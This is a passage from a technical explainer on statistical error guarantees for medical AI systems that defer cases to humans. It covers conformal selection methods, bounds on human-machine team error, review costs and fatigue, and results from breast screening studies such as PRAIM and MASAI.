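In a batch of one, the false discovery rate is the probability that the patient is accepted and the prediction is wrong, which is the per-case harm rate. If a hospital runs the method separately for each arriving patient with a limit of 5% and accepts a tenth of them, the error rate among accepted patients could be 50% without breaking the guarantee. As batches grow, the false discovery rate approaches the error rate among accepted cases.

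Batches with no selected patients matter for the same reason, because each counts as having no errors. If the system selects patients in only half of all batches, the share of wrong selections can average 10% in those batches and still meet a 5% false discovery rate.

The size of the calibration set also limits how few patients the system can select. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so selecting k of m patients requires at least m/(αk) − 1 calibration patients. With a 5% budget, selecting half of a batch requires at least 39, and selecting a tenth requires at least 199. These minimums assume the model made no errors on calibration patients at the same level of confidence.

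Gui and colleagues prove the guarantee when each new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, given the rest of the batch. Independent draws from one population satisfy this condition. Gui and colleagues apply the guarantee to radiology reports written by a model. The system releases only the reports it predicts would match an expert's and leaves the others to people.

### StratCP's tasks and results

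StratCP applies this selection to patients and adds a guarantee for those it defers. The underlying models are RETFound, for retinal photographs, and UNI, for microscope slides of stained tissue. The project's code repository, mims-harvard's *StratCP*, lists six main tasks. The eye tasks are grading diabetic retinopathy (five classes), diagnosing glaucoma (three classes) and distinguishing 39 eye conditions. The brain tumour tasks are predicting a mutation in the IDH gene, assigning one of 30 tumour subtypes and predicting survival.

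Zitnik Lab compared StratCP with simpler rules at an error budget of 5%. One rule used standard conformal prediction and selected a patient when the prediction set contained a single answer. In the survival task, a patient was wrongly selected if the model predicted survival of at least 18 months and the patient died sooner.

| Task | Wrong share among patients selected by StratCP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
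| 39 eye conditions | 4.8% (119.2 patients selected on average) | Standard conformal prediction: 4.0% (97.5 selected) |
| IDH-mutant tumours | 4.6% | Standard conformal prediction: 9.6% |
| Survival of at least 18 months | 4.6% (36.6 selected on average) | Taking the model's top prediction: 22.3%; standard conformal prediction selected 2.1 patients |

The clearest reason to use StratCP comes from the mutation task, where standard conformal prediction had almost twice the permitted error rate among the patients it selected. On the eye conditions, both methods stayed within the limit, and StratCP selected about 22 more patients by letting its error rate come closer to it. The averages imply about 1.8 more wrong diagnoses, or roughly 8% of the additional patients. A 5% limit on the average error rate allows this because the most confident diagnoses offset riskier ones.

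A single hospital batch may also differ from these averages. If 120 selected patients each had an independent 5% chance of a wrong diagnosis, there would usually be between 2 and 10 wrong diagnoses.

For the 39 eye conditions, StratCP used one error budget for all diagnoses together. That budget allows about six wrong diagnoses among 119 selected patients, even if all six are of the same rare disease. The retinopathy, glaucoma and mutation tasks had a separate budget for each possible diagnosis, which prevents this but requires enough calibration patients for each diagnosis. A second paper with the same main title, *Act or Defer* (2026), applies separate budgets to predictions from electronic health records, including length of stay, pancreatic cancer and low platelet counts. It reports the largest gains for the rarer and more serious classes.

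Deferred patients receive a set of possible diagnoses that should contain the right one 95% of the time. Calibrating these sets on all patients would give too little coverage, because the deferred patients are harder to diagnose. For example, if half the patients were selected and had 99% coverage, an overall rate of 95% would leave only 91% for the rest. StratCP instead calibrates on the calibration patients it would also have deferred. It can also use clinical guidelines to group related diagnoses, such as neighbouring stages of a disease, without losing coverage. The doctor still has to choose a diagnosis from the set, and the guarantee doesn't cover that choice.

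The expected benefit for brain tumours is fewer molecular tests. In *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, Jin, Moon and Zitnik estimate that using the slide alone to diagnose a glioblastoma without an IDH mutation saves about 8.7 days of laboratory time and $1,650. They put the annual savings in the United States at about 66,000 laboratory days and $12.5 million, which implies roughly 7,600 patients. If the system's errors reached the 5% limit, about 380 of these patients a year would receive a wrong diagnosis, and the savings estimate doesn't include the cost of those errors. The paper leaves prospective trials to future work, so the savings are projections.

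### Weighting errors by severity

A false discovery rate treats a slightly wrong diagnosis like one that leads to needless surgery. Conformal risk control can handle graded harm if the operator gives each error a loss between 0 and 1. The rule then becomes

(total loss among accepted calibration cases + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Suppose a hospital counts a missed large bleed as a loss of 1 and a missed small bleed as 0.1. With 999 calibration cases and a tolerance of 2%, the losses may total at most 19. Nine missed large bleeds and 100 missed small ones would pass, as would 19 missed large bleeds alone. The tolerance therefore sets no separate limit on the most serious errors. A hospital that wants one can calibrate a second threshold using only missed large bleeds and apply the stricter of the two. Both guarantees on average loss then hold, because a stricter threshold never increases the loss on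 any case.

The extra 1 in the formula stands for the worst possible harm to the next patient. If the harm scale runs up to death and most errors are far less serious, the hospital will probably want a tolerance that is a small fraction of the maximum. A tolerance of 0.1% of the maximum requires at least 999 calibration cases, even if none of them involved harm.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends batch selection to graded harm. Its method, SCoRE, uses e-values instead of p-values. For each new case, SCoRE computes an e-value E, a number that is zero or greater, so that E times the unknown harm is at most 1 on average. A large e-value is therefore evidence that the harm is small.

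Constructing one starts with an acceptance cutoff that treats the n calibration cases and the new case alike. If the new case falls within the cutoff, E is n + 1 divided by the total harm from all accepted cases, including the new one. Otherwise, E is zero. E times the new case's harm is then n + 1 times that case's share of the total. Under exchangeability, each case's expected share is at most 1/(n + 1), so the product averages at most 1. The new case's harm is unknown, so SCoRE computes E for every possible harm from 0 to 1 and uses the smallest result.

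### Total harm and harm per accepted case

The first of SCoRE's two rules for turning e-values into decisions limits total harm by accepting a case if E is at least 1/α. For every accepted case, αE is at least 1, so the harm is no larger than αE times the harm, which is at most α on average. Over m new patients, the expected total harm is therefore at most αm. Bai and Jin show that this rule makes the same decisions as conformal risk control.

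To limit the average harm per accepted case in a batch of m cases, SCoRE finds the largest k for which at least k cases have an e-value E of m/(αk) or more, and accepts those cases. For each accepted case, αkE/m is at least 1, so the harm is at most αk/m times E × harm. Summing over the accepted cases and dividing by k bounds their average harm by α/m times the sum of E × harm over the whole batch. Each of the m terms in that sum has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected average harm is at most α. When harm is either 0 or 1, the expected average harm is the false discovery rate.

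A limit on total harm, like a bound on the per-case harm rate, doesn't tighten when the system accepts fewer patients. Bai and Jin therefore recommend limiting total harm when there is a fixed budget for errors, and limiting harm per accepted case when the system should accept only low-risk cases.

Bai and Jin tested both rules on three kinds of graded harm. In drug discovery, the harm was the estimated difficulty of developing a molecule that turned out to be inactive. In intensive care, it was the squared error in predicting a patient's length of stay. For chest X-ray reports, they compared the model's report with an expert's on 14 findings and took a weighted sum of missed and falsely reported findings. Average harm stayed at or below the targets over 100 runs of each experiment, even for the X-ray reports, where they used only 100 calibration cases.

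In simulations, rules based on high-probability bounds accepted far fewer cases than SCoRE. The comparison somewhat favors SCoRE, because those rules limit harm for nearly every calibration set rather than on average, and because they used general-purpose margins, which are wide.

The versions of SCoRE that accepted the most cases per batch divide the e-values by random numbers between 0 and 1. The bound on average harm still holds, but two runs on the same patients could select different patients. A hospital would have to store the random numbers to reproduce a decision.

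SCoRE can also adjust for a new population by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. The guarantee holds for finite samples if the correct weights are known, but only in the limit of large samples if they are estimated. The method also assumes that similar patients have the same outcomes in both populations.

### Fixing the automation rate first

A system that outputs a set of answers can also control harm among accepted cases by choosing which cases to accept without looking at any labels, then making the sets for those cases large enough. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026; first released in December 2025) develops this approach. The operator chooses a minimum automation rate, such as 70%, and the system accepts the cases with the highest confidence. Among accepted cases, adding answers to a set never increases the loss, so conformal risk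 control works again.

For example, if 699 calibration cases are accepted and the tolerance is 10%, the total loss among them can be at most 69. The bound applies to accepted cases, so it doesn't weaken as the automation rate falls. A lower tolerance requires larger sets.

The acceptance step must treat the new case and the calibration cases alike, because an acceptance threshold computed only from the calibration cases would break the exchangeability of the accepted cases. The exact version of the method therefore includes each new case's confidence when it sets the threshold, and recalculates for every case. Its guarantee holds on average. A second version calculates both thresholds once and gives a high-probability guarantee. It requires an upper bound on the per-case loss to be at most α times a lower bound on the automation rate.

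Xu and colleagues tested both versions on more than 35,000 retinal photographs with five grades of diabetic retinopathy, using a weighted loss that accounted for the order of the grades. Both met their targets. At a tolerance of 10% and δ = 5%, the high-probability version had an average loss of 9.35%, and its sets contained 2.57 of the five grades on average. For many accepted patients, someone therefore still had to choose between two or three grades.

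The 9.35% figure is too close to the tolerance to be consistent with the published method. The calibration set contained about a sixth of the photographs, or just under 6,000. With that many cases, the safety margins in the formula should have kept the average loss below 8%, even if the operator considered only one pair of thresholds. The experiment probably used smaller margins than the proof requires, so a hospital that follows the formula should expect larger sets.

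Neither version gives any guarantee for deferred cases. Xu and colleagues leave these to human review or a more specialized model, and name this as a limitation of their method. StratCP does give the doctor a set of diagnoses that contains the right one at a known rate, but neither method bounds how often the doctor's final diagnosis is wrong.

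## When the human can also be wrong: guarantees for the person and machine together

Suppose a system that defers to a human receives 10,000 cases. The machine accepts 8,000 and gets 2% of them wrong, or 160 cases. It defers the other 2,000, which are hard, and the human gets 15% of those wrong, or 300 cases. Together they get 460 cases wrong, or 4.6%. The same human alone would have gotten 400 wrong, or 4%.

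A certificate that the error rate on accepted cases is at most 2.5% would be true here, even though the system makes 60 more errors than the person would alone. The human makes the same 300 errors on the deferred cases either way, but on the 8,000 accepted cases the machine makes 160 errors (2%) where the human would have made 100 (1.25%). If the human does equally well on deferred cases with and without the system, the system beats the human alone only by making fewer errors on the accepted cases. Any advantage over the machine alone has to come from the deferred cases.

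### Bounding the final decisions

The most direct remedy is to count errors in the final decisions, whoever makes them. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for companies deciding whether an AI agent is reliable enough for a particular task. The company chooses a threshold on one set of cases and keeps it fixed for a second set. There it records whether each final decision was right, using the machine's answer for accepted cases and the reviewer's for deferred ones. Because each decision is either right or wrong, the exact binomial bound applies to all the cases in the second set together. With 46 wrong final decisions in 1,000 cases, the upper bound on the whole-system error rate is about 5.8% at δ = 5%.

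If nobody has recorded the reviewers' answers, the company can assume a success rate for them, but the result depends on that assumption. Chatrath and colleagues therefore report the lowest success rate at which the system would still qualify. In the example above, a 5% limit allows 500 errors. The machine makes 160, so the reviewers can get at most 340 of the 2,000 deferred cases (17%) wrong. Their success rate must therefore be at least 83%, before any margin for sampling error.

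The assumed human error rate must be the rate on deferred cases, which are usually harder. An operator who used the human's overall error rate of 4% would expect 80 errors on the deferred cases instead of 300, and would estimate the whole-system error rate at 2.4%, about half its true value.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits, which ask questions such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a CT scan. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify at 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its audits to reviewers, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%.

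Deferring more cases can raise the whole-system error rate, so an operator who chooses the threshold to limit final errors can use fixed-sequence testing but not basic conformal risk control. Two recent papers extend conformal risk control to losses that can rise as well as fall. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) requires the calibration procedure to be stable, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) bounds how far the average loss can exceed the target.

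Comparing the human's confidence with the machine's is not enough to decide who should answer. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers yes-or-no questions and agents whose stated probabilities match actual frequencies. It proves that any rule guaranteed to do at least as well as the least accurate agent must essentially always follow the same agent, except when another is fully certain. To do better, an operator needs data on how the human's and machine's answers relate on the same cases.

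### Counterfactual harm and complementarity

A bound on the whole system's error rate can hide cases where the machine leads a person from a right answer to a wrong one, because it may also correct some of their mistakes. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that make a person choose from a set of answers. Such a system causes counterfactual harm when someone who would have been right alone is wrong with the system. The paper uses conformal risk control to limit how often this happens, and data from two studies with human participants show a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

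Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, let the human go first. The human lists the answers they consider plausible, and the machine then removes some and adds others. Two requirements apply to the resulting set:

- Counterfactual harm: when the human's list contains the right answer, the machine removes it with probability at most ε, the harm limit.
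- Complementarity: when the human's list misses the right answer, the machine adds it with at least a chosen probability, the recovery target.

Noorani and colleagues prove that the sets with the smallest average size that meet both requirements come from two thresholds on one score. The machine keeps an answer the human listed if its probability is above one threshold, and adds an answer the human didn't list if its probability is above the other. For example, a doctor lists pneumonia and bronchitis, and the thresholds are 5% for keeping and 40% for adding. If the model gives pneumonia 50%, bronchitis 2% and a lung clot 45%, the final set contains pneumonia and the clot.

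This form arises because every answer adds one to the set's size, but likelier answers contribute more to meeting a requirement. Listed answers count only towards the harm limit, and unlisted ones only towards the recovery target. Including the likeliest answers of the relevant kind first therefore keeps the set smallest while meeting each requirement.

A harm limit that sounds strict can still be too loose for an accurate human. If the human's list contains the right answer in 96% of cases, a 5% harm limit lets the machine remove it in up to 4.8% of all cases, while the machine can add a missing answer in at most 4%. If the machine recovers 70% of the missing answers, the harm rate has to be below 2.9% for the final set to contain the right answer more often than the human's list.

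### Calibrating the two thresholds

The operator can set both cutoffs in advance if calibration and future cases, including the human's lists, are exchangeable. Suppose the human's list contains the right answer in 800 of 1,000 calibration cases. Each case's score is one minus the probability the model assigns to the right answer. With a 5% harm limit, the cutoff for listed answers is the 761st smallest of those 800 scores. With a 70% recovery target, the cutoff for unlisted answers is the 141st smallest of the other 200. Both are standard conformal cutoffs, so both guarantees hold on average over calibration sets.

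A more accurate human makes fewer mistakes to calibrate on. As with rare events in triage, a 90% target needs at least 9 mistakes, which takes about 225 labelled cases if the human is wrong 4% of the time. With fewer than 9 mistakes, the machine adds every possible answer.

People may also change how they make their lists after working with the machine, for example by listing fewer answers where they expect it to fill the gaps. Noorani and colleagues call this Human-to-AI Adaptation. It breaks exchangeability, so they also give an online version that adjusts the thresholds after each case, as adaptive conformal inference does. This version updates only the threshold for listed answers if the human's list contained the right answer, and only the threshold for unlisted answers if it didn't.

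The online guarantee holds for any sequence of cases and any human behaviour, but only for long-run averages. With a step size of 0.05, the observed harm rate differs from its target by at most about 21/N, where N is the number of cases in which the human had listed the right answer. A similar limit applies to the recovery rate, where N is the number of cases the human missed. If the human misses 4% of cases, it takes 25,000 cases to guarantee that the recovery rate is within 2.1 percentage points of its target. Someone must also establish the right answer to every case.

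### What the experiments tested

The table shows how often each set contained the right answer and how many answers it contained on average. For the machine alone, Noorani and colleagues chose sets that contained the right answer about as often as the combined sets did.

| Task | Human's list | Combined set | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very noisy images, two answers listed | 80.1% (2.00) | 90.2% (1.49) | 90.7% (1.65) |
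| Very noisy images, one answer listed | 72.5% (1.00) | 88.2% (1.36) | 88.3% (1.48) |
| Less noisy images, one answer listed | 92.6% (1.00) | 97.6% (1.43) | 97.6% (2.27) |
| Medical diagnosis with GPT-5, one answer listed | 71% (1.00) | 91% (1.59) | 91% (1.76) |
| Medical diagnosis with GPT-4o, one answer listed | 71% (1.00) | 90% (2.84) | 88% (4.64) |

Using the human's list made the sets smaller in every row, with the largest reduction when the machine was weak. In the online tests, where the images became easier or the human's lists became longer, error rates drifted from their targets with fixed thresholds but stayed close to them with adaptive ones.

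The published settings for the noisy images seem to list the complement of the recovery target instead of the target itself. Taken literally, they set the target at 30%, which would give about 82% coverage in the first row. A target of 70% gives 90%, which matches the result.

None of these lists came from an expert at work. For the images, Noorani and colleagues ranked labels by how many annotators had chosen them, so each list combined several people's judgments. The medical lists came from a rule-based program's diagnoses of synthetic patients. In a third task, predicting crime rates, they simulated the human by adding random noise to the true answer.

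Nobody made a final decision from the combined sets either. Sets with 88.2% coverage and an average of 1.36 answers don't produce 88.2% correct decisions, because someone still has to choose when a set contains two or more answers. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a prediction set doesn't indicate how credible each of its answers is, and that there is no single best way for a person to use one. They also warn that users misread the coverage rate as a guarantee about the individual case.

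### Conversations of several rounds

People often question a chatbot's answer and ask again, so its first reply affects what they propose next. *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani et al., 2026) extends the online method to such conversations. Users decide what counts as harm. They might protect any answer in the person's latest list, or only one that the person has kept for two rounds. A conversation counts as a harm error if the machine's set omits a protected right answer in any round. The method counts failures of complementarity the same way, under a separate rule. After each conversation, the right answer is revealed and the method adjusts its thresholds.

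Over T conversations with step size η, the share with a harm error is at most ε + (1 + η)/(ηT), whatever the person or the machine does. This limit counts errors as a share of all conversations, unlike the single-round limit. If the person lists the right answer in only half the conversations, a 5% limit allows errors in up to 10% of that half.

An experiment tested this method with 50 online participants, who each completed 20 trials. In each trial, they saw a cluttered picture for one second and estimated how many shapes of one kind it contained, giving a range of three consecutive numbers. An assistant running Gemini 2.5 Flash received a noisy version of the picture and offered its own set of numbers. Participants could revise their guess after a second, shorter look.

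With the strictest assistant, participants whose initial range included the right number abandoned it in 5.1% of trials when the machine made no harm error and in 35.3% when it made one. This suggests over-reliance, but the machine may have erred mostly on pictures that people also found difficult. Random assignment of participants to assistants allows a fairer comparison. Participants whose assistant had a 30% harm limit abandoned right answers more often than those with a 5% limit, but the size of that effect is uncertain because each assistant had only about 17 participants.

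Participants also ignored much of the useful advice. In trials with another assistant where their first range missed the right number, their final answer included it only 35.8% of the time when the machine's set contained it, compared with 6.4% when the set omitted it. A recovery rate for the machine's sets therefore overstates how many final answers the machine corrects.

### Choosing among several experts

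When several people can take a deferred case, the system also has to choose one. Most methods train a model to do this, which requires many labels from every expert and retraining when the staff changes. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, propose a rule that needs no training. A conformal predictor produces a set of possible answers. If the set has one answer, the machine decides. If it has several, the case goes to the expert who has been best at telling those answers apart.

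An expert's ability to tell apart the labels in a prediction set is called segregativity. For a skin lesion with the set {melanoma, mole}, the rule for choosing an expert takes each expert's past cases in which both the right answer and the expert's answer were melanoma or mole, and computes the share the expert got right. It prefers a dermatologist who got 36 of 40 such cases right to one who got 30 of 40, even if the second is more accurate on skin lesions overall.

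The rule can overstate an expert's accuracy because it drops cases in which the expert gave an answer outside the set. An expert who correctly diagnosed 20 of 40 such lesions and gave the other 20 a diagnosis outside the set would score 100%. Making experts choose from the set would remove this problem.

The guarantee covers only the sets, which on average contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. It doesn't cover the choice of expert, the expert's answer or the accuracy of the whole team, and it doesn't directly limit the error rate on cases the machine decides itself. If α = 5% and the machine decides the half of cases whose sets have one member, up to 10% of those decisions could be wrong.

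Bary and colleagues try about a hundred values of α and keep the one with the highest accuracy on 700 labelled cases. Even the coverage guarantee requires a fixed α, so an operator can't reuse those cases to set the conformal cutoff. To certify the team, the operator would have to fix α and the choice rule, then apply the binomial bound to the team's final answers on new cases.

On both tasks, the model and the chosen experts together were more accurate than the model or the best expert alone. On photographs of everyday objects, the ResNet-18 model was 91.7% accurate and the best expert 98.95%, while the combination reached 99.2% and deferred 49% of images. On skin lesions, where the nine experts were simulated, the combination was 89.6% accurate, the model 81.2% and the best expert 80.6%. The method used 1,500 labels per expert for the photographs and 840 for the skin lesions, compared with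 50,000 and 8,000 for the trained methods. On the photographs, the strongest trained method needed roughly 11,000 to 26,000 labels per expert to reliably outperform it.

A new expert can join after labelling a small assessment set. In the skin task, this set had 140 cases, 20 for each of seven diagnoses, so at most 40 were relevant to any pair of diagnoses. An expert who is 80% accurate on a pair would typically score between 74% and 86% on that many cases, so the choice of top scorer depends partly on luck.

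### When review stops paying

Human review is worth its price only if it prevents enough errors on the deferred cases. If every error costs the same, the highest price worth paying for one review is

cost of an error × (machine's error rate − human's error rate),

with both rates measured on deferred cases. Suppose the machine would have gotten 30% of the 2,000 deferred cases wrong and an error costs $100. A perfect reviewer is worth up to $30 a case, and one who errs on 15% is worth up to $15. A reviewer who errs on 30% is worth nothing.

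Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, derive the break-even price of a human review when misses cost more than false alarms. It equals the reduction in the cost of errors divided by the share of cases deferred, assuming the reviewer is always right. Across 15 datasets, including fraud detection and hospital readmission, the break-even price rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a miss rose from 5 to 50, with the cost of a false alarm set to 1. When they allowed for reviewers' mistakes, deferral saved money only if reviewers erred on fewer than 18% of cases.

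The reported savings are less certain because Singh and colleagues give two figures for the average cost per case of the best fully automatic rule, 0.510 in the text and 0.340 in a table. When a review costs 0.5, their method saves 38.6% relative to the first figure but only about 8% relative to the second. An operator should use their own cases to calculate the review cost at which the method breaks even.

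Reviewers also have limited time. Suppose 1,000 cases arrive each day, the system defers 20% of them, and each reviewer can handle 50. Four reviewers are then fully occupied, and any random variation in arrivals makes the queue grow without limit. Singh and colleagues suggest allowing a higher error rate when review capacity runs out. This shortens the queue, but the guarantee then holds only at that higher rate.

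### Calibration data on human answers

All these methods need human answers on the calibration cases. To bound final errors, the operator needs the reviewer's answer to each deferred case, given while seeing whatever the machine would show them. To support a claim about counterfactual harm, the operator also needs the answer the person would have given alone. Someone who has already answered a case may remember it, so the operator should leave a long gap between the two readings or use different people. With different people, the operator can compare error rates but can't tell in which cases the machine led someone to change a right answer to a wrong one.

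The answers should come from ordinary working conditions, with the usual time pressure, shifts and mix of cases, and from enough people. A thousand answers from three radiologists are good evidence about those three but little evidence about whoever replaces them. Chatrath and colleagues note that, in general, the sampling unit must match the claim. A bound meant to cover future reviewers therefore has to treat each reviewer's cases as a cluster.

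Workload can change human accuracy within hours. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses data from another study, in which the share of cancers radiologists found fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. If fatigue raised the reviewers' error rate in the opening example from 15% to 20%, the whole-system error rate would rise from 4.6% to 5.6%. The bound on accepted cases would stay the same, so it would not reveal the increase.

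Mou and colleagues adjust for this by letting the deferral rule depend on the time in the session and the person's recent record. When they replayed 200 real answers from each of three image annotators, accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a rule that ignored time, although the smallest gain was within sampling error. In simulations with the same annotators' accuracy curves, most of the benefit came from learning in training how each annotator's accuracy changed over a session. Hiding the person's recent record lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Their chest X-ray test used a simulated radiologist with exaggerated fatigue. The method provides no bound on its error rate.

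Such a system can measure the person's accuracy only on deferred cases. If it stops deferring to a tired reader, it can't detect when the reader has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check.

Habituation and staff changes are harder to predict from past data. Reviewers who have seen the machine be right for months may check its proposals less carefully than they did during calibration, and a new reviewer may make different mistakes. The online methods can adapt to both, but they control only the machine's sets, so an operator who wants a bound on final decisions has to label a fresh random sample of those decisions after such a change.

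### Measuring whether deferral helps

A bound can show that a system is accurate enough without showing that deferral made it so. Palomba and colleagues treat deferral like a medical treatment and estimate its causal effect on accuracy. If the operator can also run the machine on deferred cases, the estimate is the human's accuracy on those cases minus the machine's. In the example where the human errs on 15% of deferred cases and the machine would err on 30%, deferral raises accuracy on those cases by 15 percentage points. The system defers only a fifth of all cases, so its overall accuracy rises by 3 points.

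On a chest X-ray dataset, deferral raised accuracy on the deferred cases by as much as 20.9 points, when the system deferred 20% of cases. The gain was up to 26.2 points for male patients, while the gains for female patients were smaller and not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral didn't benefit female patients, but a non-significant gain is only weak evidence that there was no benefit. On a galaxy classification task, deferral lowered accuracy when the system deferred more than 30% of images and had no statistically clear benefit when it deferred fewer.

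Sometimes only the machine's answer exists for accepted cases and only the human's for deferred ones. Palomba and colleagues then use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of the threshold. If human and machine accuracy both change smoothly with the score, a jump in accuracy at the threshold measures the effect of switching from one to the other. This design requires a record of every score and measures the effect only near the threshold. With few cases there, most estimates on real datasets were not statistically significant.

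A hospital that introduces a machine into work doctors used to do alone has the problem from the opening example. It needs to know how doctors would have done on the accepted cases, but they no longer see those cases. It can find out by running a randomized trial or by sending a random sample of accepted cases to doctors who don't see the machine's answer. The sample has to be large when the doctors and the machine are both accurate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 2% and 1.25% at the 5% significance level, the hospital would need about 4,500 accepted cases, or somewhat fewer if the doctors and the machine often make the same mistakes.

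## Breast screening: what deployed referral systems have shown

Researchers have tested referral systems on hundreds of thousands of women in breast screening, including in a randomised trial. In the German programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either sees something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for more tests. Only about 6 women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal images.

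*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed decision referral, which sets two thresholds on a model's score. The system marks examinations below the lower threshold as normal and leaves those between the two thresholds to the radiologist. If the radiologist calls an examination above the upper threshold normal, a "safety net" warns them.

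### The retrospective simulation

Leibig and colleagues used 1,193,197 examinations from eight German screening sites. On validation data, they set the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers scored above it and the upper threshold so that 98% of normal examinations scored below it. They tested the system on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two sites whose images they had not used to develop the model. Vara, the company that makes the system, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

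| | Sensitivity (cancers found) | Specificity (normal examinations cleared) |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Machine alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The machine was worse than a radiologist overall but better on the examinations where it was confident, and it correctly marked 63% of all examinations as normal. These results come from a simulation that assumed radiologists would accept every assessment the machine was confident in. The data included only cancers that the screening programme had found, so the machine was not penalised for missing a cancer that both radiologists had missed.

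The study reported bootstrap confidence intervals, which are approximate, and gave no upper bound on the share of cancers that the machine would mark as normal. An exact bound would have been easy to add. If the validation set had about 1,670 cancers, as the internal test set of similar size did, a missed share of 3% would give an exact upper bound of 3.8% at δ = 5%. Dividing δ among the four lower thresholds in the published results would raise the bound only to 4.1%.

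### PRAIM: half a million women, but no random assignment

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study of Vara's system, which analysed 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI-supported viewer. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used it, and the other 201,079 were the control group.

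This choice biased the comparison. Radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their worklist, and some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This made suspicious examinations more common in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues replaced their planned analysis with one that adjusts for the readers and the tag, and gives most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group.

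| Per 1,000 women, adjusted | AI group | Control group | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
| Invasive cancers | 5.2 | 4.8 | +7.8% (−4.3% to +21.3%) |
| In situ cancers | 1.4 | 0.8 | +67.6% (+29.6% to +116.8%) |
| Women recalled | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |

The recall result depends heavily on the adjustment. Before adjustment, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women and the control group had 38.4. Most of the additional cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some of these would never have harmed the woman, so a higher detection rate is not purely a benefit.

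### Who read the examinations marked normal

Radiologists still read every examination marked normal, so the automation rate in PRAIM was zero. They read these examinations faster, in a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for unclassified ones. But the study could not measure reading times in the control group, so it does not show how much work the system saved.

In the AI group, the machine marked 59.4% of examinations as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. The safety net warned radiologists about 2,233 examinations. They changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, and 204 of these women had cancer.

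Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations marked normal, which made up 56.7% of the total across both groups. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15% lower. This calculation subtracts the cancers that radiologists found in those examinations, but it cannot account for any they missed.

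The tags may have influenced how carefully radiologists looked. Radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 examinations tagged normal in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. However, these rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers, in groups that were not randomly assigned. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of the women with normal tags, which is evidence against careless reading.

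### MASAI: one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe the AI-supported procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so at least one radiologist read every examination. The readers saw the score and, for scores of 8 or higher, marks on suspicious areas.

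Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported detection and workload for the full trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added interval cancers in the final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

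| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether reducing readings by 44% would increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI-supported procedure passed because the upper limit was just below 1.20. The trial did not establish that interval cancers fell, since the data are also compatible with an 18% increase.

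Sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had higher sensitivity, with 76 more detected cancers but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment made the groups comparable, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have surfaced before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped some women and led to unnecessary treatment for others, but it raises the measured sensitivity in both cases.

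### Why missed cancers appear only at follow-up

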